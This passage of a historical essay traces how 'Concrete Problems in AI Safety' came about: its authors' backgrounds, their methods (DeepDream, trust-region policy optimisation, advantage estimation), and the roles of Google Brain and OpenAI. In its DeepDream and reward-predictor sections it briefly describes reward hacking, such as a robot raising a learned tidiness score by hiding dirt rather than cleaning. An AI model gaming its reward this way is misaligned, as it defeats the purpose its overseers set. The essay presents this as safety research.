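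Amodei apparently misremembered the timing of this example by a few months. He told Wiblin two years later that the incident happened when he was at Google. But Jacky Alciné, a programmer in New York, made the error public at the end of June 2015, and Open Philanthropy still listed Amodei as a researcher at Baidu that August. He may well have learned at Google how the mistake happened, since the company was still dealing with it.

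Finally, he said he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning over the past year. A system that acts in the world, such as a robot or a self-driving car, can do more damage than one that only labels things. He wanted to know whether there were principled ways to reduce the risk, and he said this was "kind of where my interest in AI safety started".

He mentioned Bostrom and Yudkowsky only later in the interview, as "another stream". He had known of their work for a while and found it quite thought-provoking, but he believed machine learning researchers should for now limit themselves to the kind of system people were actually building. He wanted the paper to fall between their work and the existing technical literature.

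### When did the interest start?

The records agree on what Amodei had read. He never claimed to have discovered the subject at Baidu, and in 2017 he repeated to Wiblin that he had long known of the AI safety community's work but hadn't been happy with how its members expressed it. He thought they discussed utility functions and incentives in very abstract terms, with many unstated assumptions and little that anyone could act on. He had made much the same complaint to Yudkowsky in person in 2013.

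His remark about where his interest started is harder to accept as it stands. He had already spent a day arguing about whether a malaria cure might contain a hidden AI, which shows an interest in AI safety. Big Technology puts the start later still, and at least two years too late, writing that he grew interested in safety at Google, which he joined in the autumn of 2015.

Amodei may have begun his story with accents and background noise, rather than with Yudkowsky, out of tact. He was promoting a paper for machine learning researchers, many of whom distrusted anything connected with superintelligence. But he was speaking to the Future of Life Institute, whose listeners didn't need to be reassured, and he brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky himself. He also left out Karnofsky, GiveWell and the meeting with MIRI, perhaps only because he was giving a short answer to a general question.

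More likely, he was describing a different kind of interest. In 2013 he was a biophysicist, mostly sceptical of MIRI's arguments, and had no way to do research on the subject himself. At Baidu he had a system that failed in a way he could measure and try to fix. His opinion of MIRI seems to have changed much less. In 2017 he still rejected the view that disaster was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem, although he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI couldn't destroy humanity.

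The 2013 transcript is the earliest record of Amodei discussing the dangers of AI, but his interest must be older, because he had already been complaining about MIRI with Karnofsky and Steinhardt. These sources don't establish when it began.

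## What did Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané bring?

Olah brought a way of looking inside neural networks and a talent for explaining them. Schulman brought reinforcement learning methods that he had developed with colleagues at Berkeley. Mané worked on machine learning software at Google Brain. Before 2016, Olah and Schulman both knew people who worried about advanced AI, but the evidence comes almost entirely from interviews they gave in 2019 or later.

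### A trial, some 3D printers and a dinner

As a high-school student, Olah joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. When Toronto hosted the G20 summit, police raided the house of another member, who had been recording where temporary cameras went up, and mistook his hobby chemicals for explosives. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview for the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah told Wiblin that he was in his first year at university at the time, went to the bail hearings, and then took a year off to attend the trial. The man was acquitted of all charges, and Olah never took a degree. The interview's introduction says he dropped out in 2009, which must be too early, because the summit was in June 2010.

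Olah now thinks this was altruistic but not especially effective. The most useful thing he did was transcribe a video of an interrogation so that the lawyers could click on a line and jump to that moment.

During long gaps in the case, Olah worked on free design software for 3D printing. He hoped it would bring printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects. He switched to machine learning after about a year.

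Olah moved from 3D printing to neural networks partly because of Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and tried out the material in a seminar in Toronto. This was just after a neural network had done strikingly well at recognising images in 2012. Olah's main collaborator on 3D printing had also dropped out. Then there was a dinner with Karnofsky and Amodei, who was already a friend. Olah explained his plans for ending scarcity, and Karnofsky replied that the project didn't seem valuable but was a great way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed, and it took him a few years to agree.

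Olah dates the dinner to 2012 or 2013, when Karnofsky and Amodei were complaining to each other about MIRI. He recalls only the conversation about printers, not any introduction to the subject of dangerous AI, and says Karnofsky did nothing to steer him towards machine learning. His accounts of the period differ. He told 80,000 Hours that Amodei was then a graduate student, but in a later conversation among the founders of Anthropic he recalled meeting Amodei at 19, when Amodei was a postdoc. The later account fits better with Amodei's 2011 thesis prize.

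Olah became interested in neural networks because they could do things that nobody knew how to write a program to do, and nobody knew what was going on inside them. He says he couldn't get this puzzle out of his head at 19 and still couldn't in 2021.

### Two years as an intern

Nielsen treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah then began writing to laboratories, sometimes spending a week on one email. Yoshua Bengio accepted him as a doctoral student in Montreal, but Olah didn't go. He gave a talk at Google instead, and Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered him an internship that lasted two years. Google Brain had about 30 people, and several had children Olah's age.

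Olah spent much of his time there writing blog posts. His tutorial on LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence while keeping a memory of what came before, has had several million views. He has said that he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining the two.

Olah thinks experts write bad explanations because they already know the terms and why the subject matters, while a reader can hold only about seven new things in mind and may not yet care. When readers complain, the expert adds more detail, which makes the explanation worse. *Concrete Problems* avoids this rather well. It uses a single cleaning robot to illustrate all five problems, so the reader has to learn only one situation, and it describes how the robot might knock over a vase before any formula appears.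 The robot may not have been Olah's idea, since nobody has recorded who thought of it, and both Amodei and Steinhardt had their own reasons to want a plain explanation.

### Making a network draw what it looks for

In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, another Google researcher, gave a talk about strange pictures he had made with a neural network. Olah dropped all his other projects to work on them. In June he, Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka published "Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks", and the pictures became famous as DeepDream.

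When researchers train a network to recognise images, they keep the images fixed and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its neurons respond. DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Let $x$ be the brightness of all the pixels and $a(x)$ the activity of one neuron. The computer works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron, and then changes all of them in the direction that makes it fire more:

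$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the change. After many repetitions, random noise turns into an image that the neuron responds to. The image tends to look like static unless the researchers also make neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in most photographs.

The more psychedelic images start from a photograph and use a whole layer of neurons. The computer changes the photograph to increase $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, which favours neurons that are already firing. Suppose a cloud looks slightly like a dog, so a neuron that responds to dogs has an activity of 0.3 and one that responds to birds has 0.1. In a simplified case where each step raises both by 10 per cent, they reach about 3 and 1 after 24 steps, and a dog is visible in the cloud. Dogs turned up everywhere because the network had learned from photographs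 that included a great many breeds of dog.

The same method can show what a network associates with an entire category. Olah and his colleagues found that images made to look as much as possible like barbells came with arms attached. A toy version shows why. Let $b$ be the amount of barbell in an image and $m$ the amount of arm, and suppose the network has learned to score barbells as

$$S = 2b + m.$$

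If $\eta$ is 0.1, each step adds 0.2 to $b$ and 0.1 to $m$. Ten steps from an empty image give $b = 2$ and $m = 1$, so the image contains an arm although the researcher asked only for a barbell. The network learned from photographs of people lifting weights, where arms were useful evidence of a barbell.

This matters when the photographs change. With $b = 1$, a barbell in someone's hand scores 3 if $m = 1$, but one lying on the floor scores only 2. If the system reports a barbell only when the score is at least 2.5, it will miss the one on the floor. The image with the arm would reveal this fault even though a test set full of weightlifters would not. So the method can sometimes reveal problems caused by distributional shift before anyone has collected data from the new environment.

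DeepDream also shows how reward hacking can arise. Suppose a robot's reward is a neural network's judgement of how tidy a room looks. A robot that maximises this reward changes the room to raise the network's score, just as DeepDream changes an image, and the room may end up scoring very highly without being tidy. Amodei and colleagues warn about learned rewards of this kind, though they support the warning with research on images that other people had altered to fool networks. Olah already had reason to take the warning seriously because he had spent hours pushing learned scores as high as they would go.

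### A map of what a network treats as similar

Olah's January 2015 blog post "Visualizing Representations" describes a way to see which images a neural network treats as similar. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and images the network treats as similar have lists that are close together. A computer can plot these lists as points on a two-dimensional map that keeps close neighbours together, so that a person can see the groups.

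Olah also wanted to compare networks with one another. Their numbers don't correspond, because the third number in one network's list may have nothing to do with the third number in another's. But the distances between images do correspond. For example, two networks might place three images as follows:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Second cat | (1, 0) | (2, 4) |
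| Truck | (5, 0) | (2, 8) |

In both networks the cats are 1 apart, and the truck is 5 from the first cat and 4 from the second, so the two networks have arranged these images in the same way even though the lists look unrelated. Olah used such distances to draw a map in which each point represented an entire network.

A map like this shows which images a network groups together but not why. DeepDream has limits too. In 2021 Olah compared it to an early step toward the microscope, when somebody held up a distorted piece of glass and noticed that parts of the view looked larger. He felt that the team had received a lot of attention for results it didn't yet understand.

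Amodei and colleagues cite both works, but only in a list of related problems near the end, under the question of how to understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing. Although Olah was one of the two lead authors, his speciality is not among the five problems. A reasonable explanation is that the paper sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design, and a system can be opaque without anything having gone wrong. When transparency comes up in the discussion of the five problems, it concerns how an agent behaves. One suggestion, which they credit to Greg Wayne, is to train an agent to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal.

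Olah's research bears more directly on the October 2013 argument, in which Amodei concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing internally. Two years later, Olah was working on that question at the company Amodei was about to join.

### Was Olah doing this for safety?

In 2021 Olah gave two reasons for studying the insides of networks: safety, and wanting to understand something that seemed incredibly crazy to him. He mentions only the second when he describes himself at 19. In the career interview, he explains in detail how he came to machine learning but not when he first became interested in AI safety.

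He was already interested in effective altruism in his early years at Google. He tried to discuss it with older colleagues a few times, and thinks they "were just confused by me". He was also friends with Amodei, so he had very probably heard the long-term worry about AI before 2016, but this doesn't show how seriously he took it.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he had no very confident view of what the safety problem was. He had often been wrong about machine learning, and he thought that theorising about safety in advance could easily lead people astray. He preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe. *Concrete Problems* also favours experiments, but Olah was speaking five years after it and may have formed some of these views in the meantime.

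Amodei and Olah had adjacent desks at Google Brain. In the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, Amodei says the paper began when the two of them decided to write down some open problems in AI safety and relate them to the machine learning of the time. He jokes that he was putting off some other project. Another founder, almost certainly Olah though the transcript doesn't name the speakers, describes the paper as almost a political project, meant to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He adds that he no longer thinks they were quite the right problems.

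That remark suggests a different sort of contribution from the research on images. Olah wanted other researchers to accept AI safety as a real subject, and he was willing to leave his own favourite question at the back of the paper to persuade them. He also wrote Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016).

### Battling robots and "The Singularity Is Near"

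Schulman's interest in AI started with *BattleBots*, a television programme in which people built remote-controlled robots to fight each other. He told Hsu (2019), in *Manifold Episode #16*, that as a child he tried to build one with some friends. Around the time he started high school, he began reading an AI textbook, and he also read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted an intelligence explosion much like I. J. Good's, with progress becoming too fast for people to follow. Schulman found this "pretty persuasive" and said it had a big effect on his thinking.

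Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, so Schulman may well have been the first of the six authors to take the idea of runaway AI seriously. But Kurzweil was an enthusiast, and his book could leave readers more excited than afraid. When Hsu's co-host asked Schulman whether it had made him happy or scared, he explained what the singularity was but didn't answer the question.

Schulman studied physics at Caltech because he wanted to understand the universe, but his summer research projects didn't excite him. He went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. New students there tried several laboratories, and the last one he tried was run by Pieter Abbeel, who worked on helicopter control and robots that fold towels. Schulman told Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley after ChatGPT had become famous, that he was soon spending all his time on this work, and he moved to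 computer science. Amodei had also gone from physics to neuroscience and then to AI.

One of Schulman's early projects was to make a two-armed robot tie knots, as a step towards stitching wounds. He came to think that such methods would never do anything very sophisticated, because each demonstration needed so much engineering of its own. Meanwhile, neural networks had become much better at vision by learning from large amounts of data. He wondered how to do the same for robots and settled on reinforcement learning.

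### Improving a robot in small steps

A reinforcement learning system has a policy, $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The obvious way to improve the policy is to make successful actions more probable, but the system learns from its own behaviour. If one update changes a robot's policy too much, the robot may start falling over, and it will then collect data only about falling.

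In "Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015), Schulman and four colleagues limited how much the policy could change at each update. In outline, the method chooses the new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ that maximises

$$E\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right]$$

while keeping

$$E\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

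The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than what the robot would usually do in that situation. The first expression is therefore larger when the new policy chooses high-advantage actions more often. The second measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that movement.

Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability, and its data suggest that left is better. Moving to 60 per cent left is a change of about 0.02, and moving to 90 per cent is a change of about 0.51. With a limit of 0.01, the robot can move only to about 57 per cent before it must collect new data. The mathematics guarantees that the policy never gets worse, but only for steps too small to be practical, so Schulman and his colleagues used larger steps without the full guarantee. The method still worked well. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, and the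 same method learned to play Atari games from the screen images.

The limit on change in Schulman's method protects the learning process rather than the agent's surroundings. *Concrete Problems* suggests limiting an agent for safety, by starting from a safe policy and restricting how far it explores away from it. Schulman's formula measures changes in the probability of an action, not how bad the action is. Suppose the office robot practically never puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An update that makes it do so just under 1 per cent of the time stays within the limit of 0.01. Many small updates can also add up to a very large change.

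Safe exploration had a more direct connection to Schulman's laboratory. *Concrete Problems* cites at least three papers that Abbeel co-wrote. In one of them, from 2012, he and Teodor Moldovan proposed that a robot should explore only places it can return from. It could enter a room with a door that opens from both sides, but not jump into a pit. *Concrete Problems* also uses robot helicopters, which Abbeel had worked on, as an example in its discussion of exploration. Schulman may have supplied some of this, though Christiano was also at Berkeley and the literature was well known.

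### Which of three moves deserved the credit?

The trust region method needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Schulman and the same four colleagues worked on how to make that estimate in "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (2015), the paper of his that *Concrete Problems* cites.

Imagine that the cleaning robot makes three moves and gets one score at the end. Which move deserves the credit? The robot has a value function, $V(s)$, that predicts how much reward is still to come from situation $s$. The first thing to calculate is how much each move changed the outlook:

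$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta_t$ is positive, things went better than the robot had predicted. The estimate of the advantage adds up the surprises from that step onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

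The designer chooses $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, to set how much credit a move gets for what happens afterwards.

Suppose the robot predicts a score of 4 before the first move, 6 before the second and 5 before the third, and then actually gets 8. For simplicity, let $\gamma = 1$. The surprises are

$$\delta_1 = 6 - 4 = 2, \qquad \delta_2 = 5 - 6 = -1, \qquad \delta_3 = 8 - 5 = 3.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first move gets $2 + 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 3 = 2.25$, the second gets $-1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, and the third gets 3. Other values of $\lambda$ give different answers:

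| Move | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With $\lambda = 0$, training would make the second move rarer, because the prediction fell from 6 to 5. With $\lambda = 1$, it would make the move more common, because the robot finished with 8 after a prediction of 6. A low $\lambda$ relies on the predictions, which may be wrong, while a high one relies on what happened later, which may have been luck. Learning is usually faster with a value in between, which has some of each error. Schulman and his colleagues combined this method with trust regions and got a simulated two-legged robot to run after the equivalent of one to two weeks of practice in real time.

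### From predicting the score to replacing it

A value function used in this way is a type of baseline, a prediction that the system compares with the actual result. Amodei and colleagues cite Schulman's paper because such baselines resemble reward predictors, which estimate the score of an episode that nobody has inspected.

The example of the three moves shows how similar a value function and a reward predictor are. Suppose the score of 8 came from a human inspector who is now unavailable. A predictor looks at the finished room and estimates 7. The last surprise is then $7 - 5 = 2$, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the three moves get 2, 0 and 2. These are fairly close to the figures from the real score, so the robot can still learn from the episode. A value function and a reward predictor can both be neural networks that learn to predict a reward from what the robot observes, so anyone who had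 built Schulman's system would know how to build a reward predictor.

The value function and the reward predictor are not interchangeable, though. A reward predictor has to evaluate the result of the last move, whereas the value function predicted 5 before that move. Using that prediction in place of the score would make the last surprise zero, so the robot would learn nothing from the move.

Mistakes also matter far more in a reward predictor than in a value function. If the value function is 3 points too optimistic about some situation, then with $\lambda = 1$ the estimated advantage of every action there falls by 3, and the best action still ranks highest. But if a reward predictor gives 10 points to a room with the dirt under the rug, hiding the dirt becomes the best action. The comparison with Schulman's work is therefore a good argument that laboratories could build reward predictors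 in 2016, but it doesn't show that the predictors would be safe to rely on.

### Meetings about AI safety

Schulman was finishing his doctorate in 2015 and considering a research laboratory or a robotics company when he co-founded OpenAI. He told Hsu that he knew some of the other founders through friends at Berkeley and "initial meetings about AI safety", when people were starting to talk about the subject. This is the best evidence that he was interested in AI safety before *Concrete Problems*, though he didn't say who organised the meetings or what he thought of them.

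He also told Manke that he joined because OpenAI was already thinking about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can. Talking about this seemed crazy in 2015, but he thought it was reasonable to start, and he wanted to work somewhere that allowed it. One of Anthropic's founders similarly recalled that in 2014 there were things in AI that you couldn't say.

Schulman has been clearer that general AI is possible than that it is dangerous. When Hsu's co-host asked him to define AI safety in 2019, he said it meant making sure that AI systems do what people want, and that there are many ways to optimise for something reasonable and get something you don't want. *Concrete Problems* says much the same about objective functions, but he had already co-written it by then, so the definition isn't evidence of what he thought beforehand. When Manke asked him about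 language models from several years later, he called an AI takeover quite unlikely and said some of the arguments for worrying about it were a little far-fetched, though he wanted to be very careful about it. If he held similar views in 2016, a paper about badly chosen rewards would have suited him well.

### Dan Mané

Mané, who later used the first name Dandelion, worked on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and especially on TensorBoard, which charts a network's progress during training. The bibliography of *Concrete Problems* lists work by each of the other five authors but nothing under Mané's name, so it doesn't show which parts Mané worked on or what led Mané to AI safety.

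## What did Google Brain and OpenAI provide?

Google Brain employed three of the six authors while they wrote *Concrete Problems* and encouraged them to publish it. OpenAI employed Schulman and paid for some of Christiano's work. People at both laboratories discussed the paper with the authors or commented on it. The authors needed almost no computing power, the resource these laboratories are best known for, because they proposed experiments but didn't report any.

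### Google Brain and its products

Google started the Brain team in 2011. The team was still small when Olah arrived, but it later had far more computing power than its competitors. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to become OpenAI's research director, estimated in an email that Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. The company later published the email (OpenAI, 2024). This was a rival's guess a year after the paper, but Google would be well ahead even if the guess was very inaccurate.

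Google's products mattered more to the paper than its chips. In 2015, when Greg Brockman was deciding whether to work on AI, a friend of his doubted that the new methods were any better than simple algorithms with lots of data. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman describes putting his phone in airplane mode and using the Google Translate app to translate printed text through the camera. The app ran mostly on deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Through such products, millions of people could now encounter a network's mistakes, as they did with Google Photos.

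Engineers who maintain machine learning products notice faults that researchers testing a model on a standard dataset may miss. D. Sculley and other engineers at Google wrote a paper on the difficulties of maintaining machine learning systems, which Steinhardt had used in his 2015 essay. Amodei and colleagues use the same paper to explain distributional shift in terms familiar to programmers.

Software usually comes with a contract. A sorting function, for example, is guaranteed to return a list in order as long as every item is a number, and anyone can check the items first. The contract for a learned model is typically only that it will do about as well as in testing if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds. Amodei and colleagues wanted models with weaker conditions that people can reason about, as in their regression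 example, where the designer assumes only that all other influences average zero. Some of the authors found this way of thinking particularly helpful. It wasn't only Google's, since the paper also cites a talk by Liang, Steinhardt's supervisor at Stanford.

### Twenty conversations

In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the Google Brain team for "a supportive environment and encouraging us to publish this work". But in the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, the speaker who is almost certainly Olah remembers spending a long time talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

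These accounts are compatible if the encouragement came partly from his efforts. He doesn't say whether he needed anyone's permission or what would have happened if his colleagues had objected. Since he wanted the paper to build consensus, the conversations were useful whether or not Google required them. Google Brain gave the authors a large group of respected machine learning researchers to persuade, which MIRI could not have done.

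### Dinner at the Rosewood

Brockman had recently left the payments company Stripe, and he already knew most of the authors. When he wanted to learn about deep learning, he asked his friends Amodei and Olah where to start. The most useful thing he read was a textbook by Michael Nielsen, whose seminar had helped draw Olah into the field. He also got back in touch with Christiano and Steinhardt, whom he knew from college, and saw the fact that such clever people were working on AI as a strong signal. Schulman soon became his co-founder at OpenAI. Of the six authors, only Mané doesn't appear in Brockman's account.

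In June 2015 Brockman asked Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, about the purpose of the AI laboratory Altman was planning. Altman replied, "To build safe human-level AI." Amodei, Olah and Christiano were on the guest list for a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park that summer, along with Musk and Sutskever. Brockman's posts differ on whether it took place in July or August. He says Altman arranged it, but according to Big Technology, Musk invited the researchers.

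The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could best make sure it was beneficial. They thought the organisation had to be a non-profit, so that nothing would compete with its mission, and had to do leading research, which meant hiring some of the best people in the world. They concluded that starting such a laboratory from nothing was "not obviously impossible".

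None of the three authors on the dinner guest list became a founder of OpenAI. Amodei was unsure about the organisation and went to Google Brain. Schulman, whom Brockman doesn't mention in his account of the dinner, did join OpenAI. He was one of the eight people Musk congratulated by email on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced.

In a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman notes that DeepMind had offered "John", presumably Schulman, $250,000 a year. OpenAI had at first offered its founding team $175,000 plus a 0.25 per cent share in groups of Y Combinator start-ups. Brockman valued 0.12 per cent at about $125,000, which would make the full share worth roughly $260,000. Schulman therefore didn't necessarily give up any money to join, although shares in young companies are riskier than salary.

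### What OpenAI's founders meant by safety

Altman began his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that in that case it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November email he said he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention this in the researchers' contracts.

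Much of the concern among OpenAI's founders was about who would control AI. Altman wanted to use it to give power to individuals, because a future in which many people had that power seemed safest to him. Musk complained in February 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The following month, Brockman told a magazine's fact checker that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

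Sharing AI widely might prevent a dictatorship without preventing any of the kinds of accidents *Concrete Problems* describes. A cleaning robot with the wrong objective function will knock over a vase no matter who owns the robot, and if a million people own the same model, all of their robots have the same fault.

Sutskever wrote about something closer to the paper's subject in January 2016, after Musk forwarded him an email, its sender's name now redacted, with a link to Scott Alexander's post "Should AI Be Open?". Sutskever summarised the worry that AI might suddenly become very powerful and that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one, in which case publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building very powerful AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

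Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in its founding announcement that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would collaborate freely with other institutions. The founders evidently didn't expect to keep the promise about publishing forever, but they had no reason to hold back a paper about office robots. Writing it jointly with Google and two universities was the kind of collaboration they had promised.

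At least some of OpenAI's founders had read the same things as the authors. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Altman had read it too and that both men met Bostrom in 2015, but the comment is not a document from the time. In his own account of how he came to AI, Brockman mentions Alan Turing and Nielsen but not Bostrom.

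### Ten months at Google

Big Technology reported that Amodei spent ten months "stuck in large-company morass" before he reconsidered OpenAI. The phrase is the reporter's, and the profile doesn't quote Amodei complaining about Google or explain what the trouble was. He told a16z's *Improving AI* that he had been at Google Brain for a year, but ten months is probably more accurate, because he arrived in autumn 2015 and told Wiblin he joined OpenAI around July 2016.

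Brockman had tried to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team. At the time, Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela, who had worked with Brockman at Stripe, and her fiancé, Karnofsky. Brockman visited often and became interested in effective altruism through Karnofsky, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima (2026) reprinted.

In May 2016, a month before the paper came out, Amodei visited Altman and Brockman and told them that "no one understood what they were doing" (R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026)). He joined OpenAI anyway. He told Wiblin he did so because it had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside the AI research people were already doing.

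OpenAI had little safety research for Amodei to join. A year later it had about 55 employees, but the safety team was still only Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. Amodei said that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He was using *Concrete Problems* to persuade people both inside and outside OpenAI.

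### The people the authors thanked

The acknowledgements name 29 people, nine for "detailed feedback and suggestions" and 20 for "helpful discussions and comments". Their affiliations aren't listed, so some of the workplaces below are less certain than others.

| Main affiliation in June 2016 | Detailed feedback | Discussions and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and the rest of Google | Greg Corrado, Peter Norvig, Rif Saurous | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jeff Dean, Marcello Herreshoff, Geoffrey Irving, Quoc Le |
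| DeepMind | Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau | Greg Wayne |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Greg Brockman, Ian Goodfellow, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Universities other than Oxford | David Andersen, Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger | Aaron Courville, Chelsea Finn, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jared Kaplan |
| Open Philanthropy | – | Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey, Holden Karnofsky |
| Oxford | – | Toby Ord |
| MIRI | – | Jessica Taylor |
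| Unclear | – | David Berlekamp, Alex Donaldson |

Fifteen of the 29 people worked at Google, DeepMind (which Google owned) or OpenAI. Only five worked at Open Philanthropy, Oxford or MIRI, and none of those five gave detailed feedback. So the authors talked with people who worried mainly about the long term, but seem to have relied mostly on AI researchers to review the text.

Employers are only a rough guide to what people believed, though. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Herreshoff worked at Google but had written the paper on truth and probability with Christiano and Yudkowsky. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, was on Scott Alexander's list of researchers who took the risk from AI seriously. Orseau had just written a paper with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to interrupt an agent safely. So at least four people in the company and university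 rows had some connection with the worry about long-term risk from AI, and three of them gave detailed feedback.

The list also includes people from organizations that were competing for staff. In December 2015 Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he wrote that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. Two months later OpenAI was trying to hire Goodfellow, whom Brockman called the best person at Google Brain. Yet Legg, of DeepMind, and Sutskever, of OpenAI, both gave detailed feedback on the paper that spring. Brockman had wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) welcomed the paper as a collaboration between institutions.

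The list in the acknowledgments is evidence of contact, but not of influence or agreement, and it is incomplete. It names only about ten people who had worked at Google that year, so at least half of the 20 researchers Olah approached at Brain aren't on it. Some of them may have been unconvinced. Yudkowsky and Bostrom aren't on it either, but the authors could still have learned from them, because people usually use the acknowledgments to thank those who helped with a paper and the bibliography to cite what they have read.

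### Did Google limit what the authors could say?

There is very little direct evidence that Google restricted what its researchers wrote. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, a former journalist, evidently Jack Clark, recalls trying to interview Amodei at a conference in 2015 and having to deal with Google's press office. The transcript is garbled at that point, so it isn't clear what the press office wanted. In any case, a company can manage interviews closely and still let its researchers write what they like.

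A few passages in the paper might reflect the authors' employer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary language model to show that a confident mistake can be offensive. Two months later, when Amodei no longer worked at Google, he used Google Photos as his example. An employee might well avoid embarrassing his company in print, but most of the paper's examples are imaginary, so this one is weak evidence of Google's influence.

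"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also says that AI is likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial", and that even small accidents matter because they could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. Google would have liked both statements. But Steinhardt had written in 2015, as a student at Stanford, that he expected AI to be good for humanity on balance, so the optimism at least didn't have to come from Google.

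"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports work on privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, but leaves these subjects to a short list near the end because it is about accidents. That explains the choice more simply than Google's influence does, although a large technology company is easy to criticise on these subjects. Three of the six authors didn't work for Google, and Christiano and Steinhardt had already published their views on blogs, where Google had no say.

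Pressure from other researchers is easier to document than pressure from managers. The Anthropic founder who recalled that there were things you couldn't say in 2014 mainly blamed academia, and thought the industrial labs had copied its aversion to risk. Another founder, who came from physics, had the impression that AI researchers were afraid of ambitious ideas because of the "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed after earlier promises failed. He imagined that this fear made safety hard to discuss too, because people only worry about powerful AI if they believe it is possible. Olah's 20 conversations fit this account, since he remembers having them with researchers rather than lawyers or executives.

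Amodei also had his own reasons for caution. In early 2016, according to To Vima, he, Karnofsky and Brockman debated how to build AI. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. The story appeared ten years later, after Amodei and Brockman had fallen out, and it concerns public announcements rather than research papers. But if it is roughly right, Amodei might have kept such predictions out of *Concrete Problems* even if Google had been happy to publish them.

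## Why did the authors write about machine learning failures and not superintelligence?

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues write that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which can lead to needless, imprecise speculation. Their example is a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective function, for which they cite Bostrom's book. They preferred to treat accidents as practical, "though often quite general" problems with modern machine learning. They wanted problems that researchers could study in 2016 and that would still matter in future systems. Some of the authors gave further reasons later, and the paper still includes the long-term worry near its end.

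### What the authors said that summer

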